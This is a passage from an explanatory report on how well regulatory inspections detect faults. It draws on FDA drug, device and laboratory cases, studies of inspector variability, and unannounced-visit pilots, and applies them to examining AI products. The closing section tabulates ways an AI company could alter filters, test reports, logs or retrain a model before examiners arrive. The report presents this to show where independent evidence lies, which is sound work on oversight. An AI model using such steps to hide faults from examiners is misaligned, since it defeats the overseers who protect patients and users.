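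Between the two visits, two former employees complained to regulators. Tyler Shultz went to New York State's health department. Erika Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, shortly before its inspectors arrived, and described what was wrong with the Edison's results. Carreyrou was already working on the story for the Wall Street Journal, which published his first article in October.

Clinical laboratories in the United States are due for inspection every two years, so an inspector would probably have come in late 2015 even without Cheung's letter. But an inspector who has read it knows that the Edisons exist and which records to ask for, which makes her much harder to steer towards the commercial analysers.

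Locking a door is a cruder way to deceive an inspector than Able's, and easier to detect. The inspector could have compared the laboratory's list of tests with the machines she had seen, and asked where the other tests were done. Able left every room open and deceived inspectors through its documents.

### Synchron and Panexcell: fraud visible from a distance

In September 2021, FDA told drug companies that it would not accept studies from two Indian laboratories, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab, because it had concluded their data were unreliable. Like Semler, both laboratories tested generic drugs for other companies, which had to repeat the work elsewhere. This time, much of FDA's evidence came from analyzing data that companies had already sent in.

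An invented example shows roughly how FDA's team reasoned at Semler, where the swapped samples produced pairs of almost identical curves. One volunteer's blood contains 12, 40, 31 and 9 units of a drug at four set times, and another's contains 12.2, 40.9, 31.5 and 9.2. Either set of numbers would look ordinary on its own, but the pair is suspicious because the second set is about 1.02 times the first at every point, and two people's bodies rarely handle a drug so similarly.

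At Semler, the team knew from a spreadsheet which 20 pairs to plot. Without such a guide, a reviewer has to compare every volunteer with every other. A study with 60 volunteers has 1,770 possible pairs. Comparing them on paper would take an inspector a week, but a computer can do it almost instantly. The computer can also compare one study with others from the same laboratory, including studies for different customers, which an inspector on a visit may never see side by side.

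The evidence was on site, but it was spread across files that each looked normal on their own. A careful forger could still defeat this method by adding enough random variation to hide the copying. FDA also could not tell from an odd pattern alone who produced it or how, so it would still want to examine samples and original records and talk to staff.

Late discovery is harmful because companies keep relying on the bad data. In 2011, FDA concluded that years of tests from Cetero Research's Houston laboratory were potentially worthless. About 100 drugs were affected, according to ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know Relied on Tainted Data*. FDA did not name them and took none off the market, but its European counterpart pulled seven medicines that Cetero had tested, as Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports.

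### Infusion pumps: nobody was hiding anything

An infusion pump delivers fluids or drugs into a patient's body at a set rate. In April 2010, FDA launched an initiative to make these pumps safer. In the paper announcing it, the agency wrote that it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths, and that manufacturers had carried out 87 recalls. Some of the problems were mechanical or electrical, some came from confusing screens, and others were software faults.

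One such fault is "key bounce", in which the pump registers one key press as several. A nurse who types 10 may get 100. If she does not notice, the patient receives the drug at ten times the intended rate.

Each of the 56,000 reports describes an event that somebody linked to a pump, but the pump may not have caused it. The total is therefore not a count of failures, let alone software failures. Still, FDA concluded that many of the problems came from the pumps' design and engineering.

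A factory visit would probably not have caught key bounce before the first complaint. The faulty program was in every pump on the production line, but the factory had copied it correctly, the staff believed it worked, and the records accurately described the tests the maker had thought to run. An inspector could have asked to see the keypad tests. But if the maker had tested only slow, firm presses and the fault appeared only with quick, light ones, the results would have shown no fault.

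That changed once pumps were in use. Nurses and hospitals complained to the makers, who kept the complaints on file. An inspector who read those files could then have spotted a pattern that the maker had ignored, although some patients had already been exposed to the fault.

### Hidden on purpose, or unknown to everyone?

| Case | What was on site | Why inspectors missed it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
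| Able | Original failing results and an audit trail | They checked paper records | People inside the company |
| Theranos | The company's own blood-testing machines | Staff reportedly kept the inspector away from the room | Former employees and a reporter, then a second inspection |
| Synchron and Panexcell | Implausible blood measurements | Each file could look normal alone | Statistical analysis of submitted data |
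| Infusion pumps | Software with unrecognised faults | No record mentioned the faults | Reports of harm, and recalls |

In the first three cases, someone on site knew or could easily have known the truth. People who conceal something must change each new result, keep the paperwork consistent and stop colleagues from talking. This gives outsiders several chances to find out, for instance when a chemist finds the wrong bottle or a log that nobody can switch off keeps the original number. But the firm is working against the inspector, so she cannot take its documents at face value.

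With the pumps, nobody resisted or had anything to confess. The quickest way to expose a false document is to ask the person who supposedly did the work, but that doesn't help when the person honestly believes the product is sound. Only a better test or experience in use can reveal such a fault. The same is true of the pharmacy chatbot that stops warning about overdoses in very long conversations, as long as no pharmacist has noticed the problem.

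Some cases lie between the two, as when a manager suspects a fault and avoids running the test that would confirm it. He then has no test result to hide. An inspector can cite the missing test, but she may never learn whether he skipped it out of ignorance or to avoid creating a record of the fault.

These examples are all cases that eventually came to light, so they are not a fair sample of what inspectors miss. They exclude frauds that no insider reported and faults that never caused a noticeable injury, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

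### Is a tip any use without a power of entry?

A defender of inspection can accept all this and reply that a tip is only an allegation. Someone has to establish whether it is true, which products it affects and who was responsible, and a company with a secret will not voluntarily open its databases to outsiders.

The Able case supports this reply. An insider could tell the FDA that chemists faked tests, but could hardly have listed every false result from six years. Investigators compared reports with the original data, batch by batch, and the government later obtained guilty pleas. If they could only have requested documents, Able could have sent them the same tidy paperwork that had satisfied earlier visitors.

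Even with those powers, acting on a tip can take years. Dinesh Thakur, an employee at Ranbaxy, a much larger generic drug maker, revealed that the company had fabricated data to win approvals. After a long fight with FDA, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony counts in May 2013, almost nine years later, and agreed to pay $500 million, according to Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013).

Even so, routine inspections missed the fraud. FDA could enter Able's plant throughout the fraud and did so repeatedly, but it had no reason to distrust the records until insiders gave it one. Able stopped shipping on 19 May, while the investigators were still at work, and cited its own internal review. We cannot know whether its managers would have done that without FDA in the building.

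Powers other than entry also matter. FDA could refuse the Synchron and Panexcell studies because an applicant has to prove that its drug works like the original, and a study whose data are not credible can't prove that. To judge the studies, the agency needed detailed data from every applicant and staff who could analyse them. For the pumps, it relied on rules that require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. Those reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so as part of the 2010 initiative FDA also offered to analyse the pumps' software code before manufacturers applied to sell the devices.

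## How much do inspectors' skills change what they find?

Whether FDA takes action after inspecting a drug plant depends heavily on which investigator it sends. But investigators who find more faults may just be stricter, not better at detecting them. One way to tell is to compare inspection results with later product recalls. The main study to do this, on medical devices, suggests that an investigator's first visit to a plant is more informative than her later ones.

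### Same plant, different investigator

In a draft paper, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed 14,162 inspections that 783 FDA investigators made at 3,753 drug plants between 1990 and 2003. They built a statistical model to predict whether an inspection would end with "official action indicated", FDA's most serious classification. The model accounted for what the plant made, how long ago FDA had last visited, the reason for the current visit, and whether the previous visit had received the same classification. It also included a separate term for each of the 309 busiest investigators, to measure how far that investigator's results differed from those expected for the plants she visited.

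Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. The difference from the average was statistically significant for 18% of the investigators. Inspections by this group raised the probability of official action by 17 percentage points on average, and the most extreme investigator raised it by 44 points.

FDA might send its toughest investigators to the worst plants, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Macher and colleagues added a term for each of the 337 most frequently inspected plants, so the model could compare different investigators at the same plant. They still found substantial variation among investigators. They also learned that FDA tries to vary who inspects which plant, to keep investigators from growing too close to a firm. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a manager with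 a serious tip may still assign someone known for handling such cases well.

### Training and practice

Macher and colleagues then looked at which courses each investigator had taken, and how many inspections she had done in the previous 12 months.

| Investigator's background | Change in probability of official action |
|---|---|
| Took the course on sterilisation | Up about 26 points |
| Took the course on pre-approval inspections | Down about 22 points |
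| Took the course on making active ingredients | Down about 33 points |
| Did 10 inspections in the past year, compared with 5 | Up 20 points |
| Did 15 inspections in the past year, compared with 5 | Up 24 points |

Investigators who had recently inspected more plants were more likely to recommend action. Inspections from the year before that made no difference, or slightly reduced the likelihood when the model controlled for the individual plant. Macher and colleagues suggest that the effect of practice fades because investigators forget.

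The results for training are more puzzling, because two of the three courses were associated with fewer sanctions. The course on active ingredients may have taught investigators which oddities are harmless, or those who took it may have gone on to inspect a different kind of plant. The result for the pre-approval course is statistically weak.

These effects are too large to apply to FDA inspections in general. In fiscal year 2019, only 13% of drug inspections ended with "official action indicated", so the chance of that outcome in a typical inspection could not fall by 33 percentage points. The plants in the study had a worse record, and more than half of the inspections studied followed one with that outcome.

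Pharma Manufacturing reported early results from the project, in which investigators were 7% more likely to detect violations after FDA's basic drug school than before it. It also reported that Macher had concluded that training matters, but had warned his audience not to read too much into the numbers yet. In the later draft, the basic course is not among the significant effects.

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson published the final paper, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) cites it as evidence that FDA investigators differ considerably, so the published version kept the draft's main finding. The figures for individual courses come from the draft and deserve less confidence.

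### Stricter, or better at detecting?

Macher and colleagues interpret the effect of recent practice as a sign that busy investigators are better at detecting violations. That is plausible, but a count of sanctions can't show it.

Suppose two investigators each inspect 100 similar plants, and 20 plants in each group have a hidden fault that will later lead to a recall. The first investigator sanctions 10 plants and the second sanctions 30. The second investigator's 30% sanction rate doesn't show whether she is better at finding faults or merely stricter. Picking 30 plants at random would catch about 6 faulty ones, so if only 6 of her 30 are faulty, she has done no better than chance and is merely stricter. If 18 are faulty, she is very good at her job.

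Recalls are a better measure because they happen later and depend mostly on how the product performs, but they are still imperfect. If a sanction makes the firm fix the fault, no recall follows, and a correct finding looks like a false alarm. A good inspection can also trigger a recall, as one may have done at Able. And a fault that nobody notices never leads to a recall.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) made this comparison for medical devices. Its data covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The paper's model estimates how the risk of a recall at any moment depends on what has happened at the plant, and it allows for plants with several recalls.

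Overall, bad inspection results predicted later recalls. But an investigator's results became unreliable predictors as she gained experience of a particular plant. According to Ball, they were highly predictive only on her first inspection there.

Recall risk also rose when the same investigator returned to a plant, whatever the inspection had found. Compared with the risk after her first visit, it was 21% higher after her second and 57% higher after her third. A group of plants expected to have 10 recalls in the year after a first visit would be expected to have about 12 after a second and about 16 after a third.

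Siemsen thinks this happens because managers and investigators get to know each other, which may allow the plant to relax its standards. The researchers estimated that never sending the same investigator to a plant twice would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, and cost the FDA $800,000 in extra travel. If that estimate is right, preventing each recall would cost only about $8,000.

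Repeat visits by the same investigator may not be the cause of the additional recalls. FDA did not assign investigators at random, and plants that see the same person three times may differ from the others in ways the model did not account for. For example, FDA may send an investigator back because she already understands a difficult problem at the plant. The problem would then cause the additional recalls, and sending someone new would not help. Many device recalls, including those of the infusion pumps, also come from design flaws that an investigator is unlikely to catch at the factory.

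### Why might a familiar inspector see less?

Jin and Lee studied 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. On about 27% of visits, the inspector was new to the restaurant. These inspectors reported 9.36 violations on average, about two more than inspectors who had been there before.

The number of violations found goes up when a new inspector arrives, drops sharply when she returns, and goes up again when someone else replaces her. If it had dropped only because the restaurant was cleaner, her replacement would have found fewer violations too.

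Jin and Lee think there are two causes. The first is that restaurant owners learn what a particular inspector cares about. If she always checks the fridge's temperature, the owner keeps the fridge cold but may neglect the drains. Her replacement, who cares about drains, then finds many problems. The second is that inspectors pay less attention once they know a place. On a first visit an inspector has to look everywhere, but on the second she tends to return to where she found problems before.

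Jin and Lee adjusted for how strict each inspector was and which violations she tended to report. After this adjustment, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on her own second visit. They attribute this difference mostly to attention.

Jin and Lee doubt that corruption explains the gap. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a restaurant had little reason to bribe anyone. An owner who wanted to pay a bribe would also have done it on the first visit. The gap doesn't seem to come from the state sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants either, since it remained when Jin and Lee corrected for how the state assigned inspectors.

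Florida gave every new inspector at least 120 hours of training in the first year, but inspectors still differed widely. More uniform training could narrow the differences in strictness, but it would not stop an inspector's attention from fading on a second visit. Rotating inspectors addresses both problems. A study that Jin and Lee cite found the same pattern in audits of working conditions in global supply chains, where auditors reported more violations at places they had not audited before.

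This fits with what Macher and colleagues found about practice. An investigator seems to stay sharp by inspecting many different plants, and to notice less when she keeps returning to the same one. Drug plants differ from restaurants, though, because an investigator may need most of her first visit just to learn how a complicated laboratory system works, while someone who already knows it could start on the audit trail straight away. The device study suggests that familiarity still does more harm than good, at least in factories.

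### How FDA taught investigators to look behind the printout

The investigators who kept passing Able had a more specific weakness, which was that they looked only at paper records. In *Guess Who's Coming to Inspect R&D?*, McDowall (2023) counts seven pre-approval inspections in which they did this. New investigators with the same habit would not have helped much.

FDA already required its inspectors to check that data were authentic, but they also needed to know where a chromatography system stores results that a firm has not reported.

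FDA issued new instructions in 2010. They took effect in 2012, after the agency had trained its inspectors, according to McDowall, who describes them as FDA's response to Able. They gave investigators three objectives:

- Find out whether the plant is ready to make the drug on a commercial scale.
- Check that the plant's methods and equipment match the application.
- Audit the integrity of the data.

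A 2019 revision put more weight on the kinds of laboratory violation that investigators had found since 2010. In 2022, FDA added a fourth objective, which covers how seriously the firm takes quality while developing a drug.

The new instructions did not take effect until seven years after Able's collapse, even though FDA knew exactly what its investigators had overlooked.

There are signs that specialised investigators helped FDA find more violations. Farquhar (2015), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a post on a blog about FDA law, counted 35 warning letters that FDA sent to mainstream drug makers over manufacturing violations between July 2013 and May 2015. Twenty-two of them involved data integrity. Farquhar attributes the large number of letters partly to more foreign inspections and partly to specialised investigators. He singles out Peter Baker, an investigator stationed in India,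 as especially gifted at finding tests that laboratory staff had not properly recorded or reported.

Strictness is a weaker explanation here than it was in the studies of sanctions. Whether a production room is clean enough is partly a matter of opinion, and Farquhar notes that some people found FDA's experts on sterile manufacturing unreasonably strict. But whether a deleted test result is on a hard drive is a matter of fact, so an investigator who recovers more deleted results is detecting more, however strict she is about what should follow.

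It is less clear how much of this came from the training. FDA was also inspecting more plants abroad, where 30 of the 35 letters went, and one talented investigator can account for many findings. Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained investigators at the same plants.

FDA's 2026 version of the instructions allows inspection teams to include specialists from its drug centre as well as field investigators. The same revision strengthens FDA's policy of deciding case by case whether to inspect, and even well-trained investigators can't find hidden data at a plant the agency decides not to visit.

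### A workforce that keeps starting over

Training an investigator takes years, and many leave soon afterwards. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states that FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of drug investigators from October 2021 to June 2024 and lost 105 from it. The pool had about 230 positions, and the share that were vacant rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024.

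By May 2024, about 63% of FDA's drug investigators had joined within the previous five years. Officials told GAO that a new investigator typically needs two to three years of experience before she can inspect foreign plants on her own, and 36% of the main pool had not yet reached that point. In FDA's foreign offices, seven of nine investigator positions in China and four of seven in India were vacant.

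Officials said travel was the biggest reason investigators left. Investigators spend between 25% and 75% of their time on the road, and one trip to China took 41 hours in transit. An investigator on a three-week trip to three plants may have to submit her report on the first plant before she gets home. Most of those who left (61%) took other jobs within FDA. At least 42% of those who moved to other FDA centres did so for the same salary, so higher pay alone would not have kept everyone.

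Training newcomers also slows down veteran inspectors. GAO counted 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019, and FDA blamed the drop partly on having fewer investigators available.

GAO measured how many inspections FDA could do, not how much each investigator missed. Turnover may even help slightly, because it makes a plant more likely to get an investigator who has never been there. But the device study's case for rotation depends on the new investigator being competent, and an agency can rotate people only if it has enough of them. If skills fade after a year without practice, as Macher and colleagues' results suggest, an investigator who spends her time traveling or filling in for absent colleagues elsewhere may also get worse at the job.

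The situation at FDA had not clearly improved by late 2026. In March 2025, the US health department proposed to cut the agency's workforce by about 3,500. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the cuts spared inspectors but removed more than half of the staff who booked their travel, so inspectors now arrange most of it themselves. Michael Rogers, who spent nearly 35 years in FDA inspection jobs, told Perrone to expect "high attrition, younger and less experienced investigators" unless the agency gives people better reasons to stay.

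GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* reports that FDA had not carried out the 2024 recommendation on drug investigators by December 2025. In March 2026, FDA told GAO that it was filling vacancies and looking for ways to reduce each investigator's workload. In August, FDA (2026) announced a new council to coordinate inspections across the agency and promised to invest more in training. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, found more than 1,000 vacancies in November across the whole agency, not just among inspectors.

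### Toyota: how long does it take to read the code?

FDA investigators had to learn to search a laboratory database. Judging whether a program could ever do something dangerous takes rarer skills, and in 2010 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to bring in outside experts to do it.

Drivers had complained that their Toyotas sped up without warning. Investigators already knew of two mechanical causes, floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck. But in these cars, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer controlled how far the throttle opened, so some people suspected the software or electronics. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate because it had specialists in computer-controlled systems.

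NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the problem. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, partly with automated tools that search for common programming errors, and tested the hardware, including its response to electromagnetic interference. They found no electronic fault that would explain the reported cases of dangerous high-speed acceleration. They identified a combination of two faults in the pedal sensors that could in theory open the throttle without setting off a warning, but had no evidence that it had caused accidents.

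In its 2011 report, NASA wrote that failing to prove that Toyota's electronics had caused unintended acceleration did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, was much less careful, telling reporters that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, "period".

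A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the episode in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). It thought that, given the evidence, NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. But it was troubled that the regulator could not convincingly answer public concerns about car electronics by itself. It recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of outside technical experts and learn more about how manufacturers make their electronics safe.

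The code was examined again in a lawsuit over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, studied it with a team in a secure room over more than a year. At the trial in October 2013, he testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the tasks running on the throttle computer. That task also performed several of the safety checks, so the throttle could stay open and the computer might not react. His side had tested this by stopping the task in real Camrys.

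Barr also said that NASA had worked from incomplete information. He said its engineers wrongly believed that the 2005 Camry's main processor had a form of error correction for its memory, and that they had not seen the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. If he is right, NASA's problem was partly a lack of access. Even skilled reviewers can go wrong if they have to trust the company's description of the hardware.

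The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota denied that its software was to blame and argued that nobody had shown the fault occurring in normal driving. The plaintiffs only had to persuade the jury that a defect probably caused the crash, not prove it scientifically. Barr's theory is also very hard to check by inspecting the car, because a task that stopped this way would leave no record of it once the engine was off.

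Barr's team had more time than NASA and, by his account, better access, and it reported more faults. It was also working for people who were suing Toyota, which gave it an incentive to interpret its findings severely. Researchers can compare drug and device inspectors' findings with later recalls at the same plants. They had no similar test for the Toyota findings, and engineers still disagree about whether the software ever caused a crash.

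## How much does a clean inspection prove?

A clean inspection usually proves little by itself. It lowers the chance that a plant has a serious fault, but by how much depends on how likely the inspector was to find such a fault. In September 2026, the Indian drug maker Alembic announced that FDA had made an unannounced visit to its laboratory in Vadodara and issued no Form 483, according to Business Standard's *Alembic Pharma clears USFDA inspection at Vadodara bioequivalence facility* (2026). The laboratory, like Semler, checks whether generic drugs behave like the originals. A patient who takes one of those generics might reasonably wonder how much this result should reassure them.

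### Three things that have to go right

An inspector finds a fault only if it has left a trace, she looks at the trace, and she recognises it for what it is. Her chance of success is therefore a product:

chance of detection = chance of a trace × chance that she samples it × chance that she recognises it

Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. If the first is 80%, the second is two in three, and the third is three in four, she finds the fault 40% of the time. These inputs, like those in the worked examples below, are invented to show the arithmetic.

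Detecting a failure takes several steps, and their chances of success multiply, so one very low chance makes detection unlikely. Able's computer had kept the traces, but investigators were not looking there. The infusion pumps showed no trace of a problem before the first complaint, so a more diligent inspector would only have read more clean records.

Inspectors can fail to recognize a problem because of a language barrier. At foreign plants, FDA generally relies on the firm to provide an interpreter, who may be one of the firm's own employees. In *COVID-19 Complicates Already Challenged FDA Foreign Inspection Program*, GAO director Denigan-Macauley (2020) told the US Senate that 14 of 18 FDA investigators had concerns about relying on such interpreters. One had visited a Chinese plant that promised English-speaking staff but had none, and ended up interviewing people through a phone app.

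### How many records are enough?

The chance of sampling a trace is the easiest of the three to calculate. If a share p of the records is bad and the inspector picks n of them at random from a large pile, her chance of seeing at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the records are bad and an inspector picks n of them at random, the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the records are bad and she reads 50, she has a 39.5% chance of reading at least one bad record. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to read about 300.

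Inspectors rarely pick records at random, which can raise or lower their chance of finding a bad one. If a tip leads an inspector to a set of records in which 10% are bad, reading fifty of them gives her a 99.5% chance of finding at least one bad record. If the firm picks the fifty, her chance may be zero. Bad records also tend to cluster. If they all come from one analyst's work in March, she won't find any by reading June's records.

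Time limits the sample too. An inspector who reads fifty records a day would get through 250 in five days, raising her chance of seeing a bad one from 39.5% after the first day to 92%. This matters for the one-day inspections that FDA tested in 2026 at sites an AI system had rated low-risk. If the rating is right, a clean inspection is expected, but most of the reassurance then comes from the rating and little from the inspection. According to FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026), FDA was developing measures of how long these visits last, how often investigators extend them, and how useful the findings are. None of these directly counts the faults that a longer visit would have caught.

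Inspection can be much less likely to catch failures in AI outputs. If the pharmacy chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, an examiner who reads 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. At 200,000 answers a day, the chatbot would give pharmacists about 20 dangerous answers daily.

When n trials produce no failures, statisticians use the "rule of three" to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of no failures in n trials if the failure rate is p, equal to 5%. For small p, this happens when np is about 3.

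To show that the chatbot's failure rate is below one in 10,000, the examiner therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials. Reading the answers at one minute each would take 500 hours. If she finds one dangerous answer, she needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second dangerous answer.

She could have a program check the answers, but it may not recognise every dangerous one. If it misses half of them, she needs 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use. If the chatbot stops warning about overdoses only in very long conversations, 30,000 short ones provide no evidence about that fault.

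### What a clean visit does to a belief

If 20 of 100 plants have a serious fault, an inspector who visits them all, has a 40% chance of catching each fault, and never reports a fault at a sound plant will catch 8 of the 20 on average. The other 92 plants get a clean result, but 12 of them are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated chance that a plant has a serious fault from 20% to 13%.

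Other starting points give different answers:

| Chance of a serious fault before the visit | After a clean visit that catches 10% of faults | After one that catches 40% | After one that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 17% |

A clean result from a weak inspection barely lowers the chance that a fault exists. The FDA veteran mentioned earlier guessed that a routine visit covers about 5% of a manufacturer's operations. If a fault is equally likely to be anywhere in those operations and shows up in only one place, a clean visit would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 19%.

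More visits help if they are independent, meaning that a miss on one visit does not make a miss on the next more likely. If each of three independent visits has a 40% chance of catching the fault, about 4 of the 20 faulty plants pass all three, and a plant that passes all three has about a 5% chance of having a serious fault.

But if all three inspectors have the same blind spot, the first visit catches the 8 faults they can detect and the next two also miss the other 12. The chance of a hidden fault stays at 13%, even after three clean reports. Able passed seven pre-approval inspections. If each had independently had a 40% chance of exposing the fraud, all seven would have missed it only about 3% of the time, so a shared blind spot is a better explanation than bad luck.

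Inspectors can share a blind spot because of their training, or one inspector can develop one by returning to a firm she knows. Tight schedules may also create blind spots. Investigators on a three-week foreign trip have little room to extend a visit, and one told GAO that an investigator may start in the area where the previous inspection found problems. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if every visit starts where the last one found problems, investigators may not reach another part of the plant for years.

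Counts of findings are not enough to work out the real values of the 20% and the 40%. Denigan-Macauley reported that 8% of foreign drug inspections from fiscal years 2012 to 2018 ended with official action indicated. That could mean that about 20% of the inspections were of plants with a serious fault and inspectors caught 40% of those faults, or that about 10% were and inspectors caught 80%.

The FDA could better estimate how often its inspectors detect faults by sending a second team to some plants without telling it what the first team had found. If the second team finds 4 of the first team's 10 faults, its chance of detecting a fault is roughly 40%. This estimate would probably be too high, because the first team's list would leave out any faults that neither team can detect.

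### What changes when the firm knows the date?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the plant looks the same whether or not the firm expects an inspection. Advance notice gives the firm time to remove traces of a fault. If it removes half of them, the chance of a trace in the first example falls from 80% to 40%, and the chance of detection falls to 20%. A clean visit then lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20% to about 17%.

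Some firms do use the time this way. Staff at International Laboratories, the Thai company mentioned earlier, made up investigation documents to prepare for FDA's visit. A firm may also use the time to fix a real fault. That is good for patients, but the inspector then learns less about how the plant normally runs.

Plants in the United States almost never get notice of a drug inspection. Foreign plants generally got about 12 weeks' notice when the investigators travelled from the US, Denigan-Macauley reported. In fiscal year 2018, such investigators took part in 90% of FDA's drug inspections in India and 73% of those in China. Investigators stationed in those two countries gave five days' notice or less, and in India sometimes only half an hour.

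Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed, 14 saw drawbacks in giving foreign plants advance notice and 12 generally preferred to give none. They said plants used the time to clean up and write new procedures. Three thought notice could help in some cases, such as pre-approval inspections. One investigator favoured surprise visits but pointed out that FDA had no data on whether surprise visits worked better.

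### India, 2014

FDA could have collected such data in India. Altaf Lal, who took over its India office in mid-2013, proposed making every inspection in the country unannounced or at short notice, according to a New York Times article by the journalist Katherine Eban, quoted by the blog Chemjobber (2019). He won approval for the experiment that December, and Eban writes that the results were "instantaneous."

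Her account also shows that an unannounced visit may not be a surprise. In January 2014, the FDA planned to arrive at a plant in northern India on a Monday. Peter Baker, the investigator known for finding unreported tests, feared that the managers had heard about the visit, so he and a colleague arrived a day early.

The initiative ran until August 2015 and gave plants one business day's notice or less. According to a January 2022 GAO report, FDA decided not to extend it because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for judging the results, and because the agency still had to analyse the data it had gathered. FDA kept some of the practices, such as no longer involving plants in investigators' travel arrangements. Plants had previously booked the investigators' hotels.

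So after 19 months, FDA had striking anecdotes but no proper comparison. Until June 2020, its inspection database had no field for whether a visit was announced. In July 2020, because of the pandemic, the agency began announcing all its inspections, foreign and domestic.

### The second experiment

FDA resumed unannounced foreign inspections in March 2022, this time with a plan for evaluating the results. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) describes a pilot in India and China that will compare about 250 unannounced inspections with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024, investigators had begun 142 of these inspections, 110 of them unannounced.

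Unannounced inspections have practical drawbacks. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they weren't ready. At two others, inspectors from another country were already on site.

The pilot has moved slowly. RAPS relayed reports that FDA paused it after losing many of its travel staff in April 2025. In October 2025, Sweeney said it was about 61% complete and the evaluation was still in progress.

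In May 2025, without waiting for the answer, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, arguing that foreign firms should face the same scrutiny as American ones. By August 2026, according to FDA, the share of unannounced inspections had risen from 47% to 87% at its India office and from 19% to 61% at its China office.

In India, the share of inspections that were surprise visits rose from 47% of 139 in one fiscal year to 87% of 76 partway through the next. The number of surprise visits was about the same, at roughly 65 and 66, while announced visits fell from about 74 to 10. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* later reported an FDA official's statement that the agency had made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries than the year before. Neither the shares nor the totals show whether the surprise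 visits found more problems.

### Were the compared plants alike?

In its May 2025 announcement, FDA also stated that, despite the warning foreign firms get, it "found serious deficiencies more than twice as often" at their plants as in domestic inspections. This does not show that surprise visits would reveal more, because the comparison is between foreign plants and American ones. The foreign plants had more findings and usually had notice, though the notice presumably did not cause the extra deficiencies.

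The two groups probably differ in many other ways. FDA picks plants by risk, and the announcement covers food as well as medicines, so the mix of products may be different at home and abroad. The announcement also gives no years or counts. GAO's figures for drug plants alone show a much smaller gap. From fiscal years 2012 to 2018, investigators found deficiencies of any kind in 64% of foreign inspections and 59% of domestic ones. FDA's claim concerns only serious deficiencies, so both could be true. But in fiscal year 2025, as mentioned earlier, a larger share of drug inspections in the United States than in China ended with a classification of "official action indicated".

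Comparing announced and unannounced visits within one country is better but can still mislead. FDA's China office used to make for-cause inspections without notice but gave plants five business days' notice of routine ones, so comparing the two groups would mostly have meant comparing suspected plants with ordinary ones.

The current pilot has a similar problem. For safety, FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas most inspections have traditionally had one. If the unannounced visits find more, the second investigator may be the reason. The pilot also counts a visit as unannounced if the plant gets up to 72 hours' notice, which is enough time to destroy many records.

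To isolate the effect of surprise, FDA would have to assign similar plants to the two groups at random and send the same number of investigators to each. Even then, 250 visits per group would probably be enough to detect a doubling in the rate of serious findings from 8% to 16%, but not a rise from 8% to 11%.

It is still reasonable to think that surprise helps, though how much is unknown. Most of the investigators GAO asked thought it did, and at least one firm is known to have forged documents before a visit.

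### What an AI company could change before a visit

Some investigators told GAO that they could find serious faults even on announced visits by checking the time stamps in electronic records. That works only if the firm can't alter the records. An AI company usually controls its own systems, so an examiner would want copies of the records held by someone outside the company.

The pharmacy chatbot's maker might have the following options once it knows that examiners are coming:

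| Record | What the company could do | Who else might hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and filters around the model | Switch to a stricter version for the week of the visit | Customers who saved earlier answers |
| Test reports | Rewrite or remove a bad result | An outside tester who ran the test or received the report |
| Complaints | Delete the unread queue | The pharmacists who wrote them |
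| Logs of computer use and access | Edit them, or let them expire | A cloud company that rents out the computers |
| The model itself | Retrain it to hide or fix a known fault | An outsider who holds a copy |

Three days' notice would be enough for most of these. Retraining and checking a model could take longer, so 12 weeks' notice would give the company time to do it, while three days might not.

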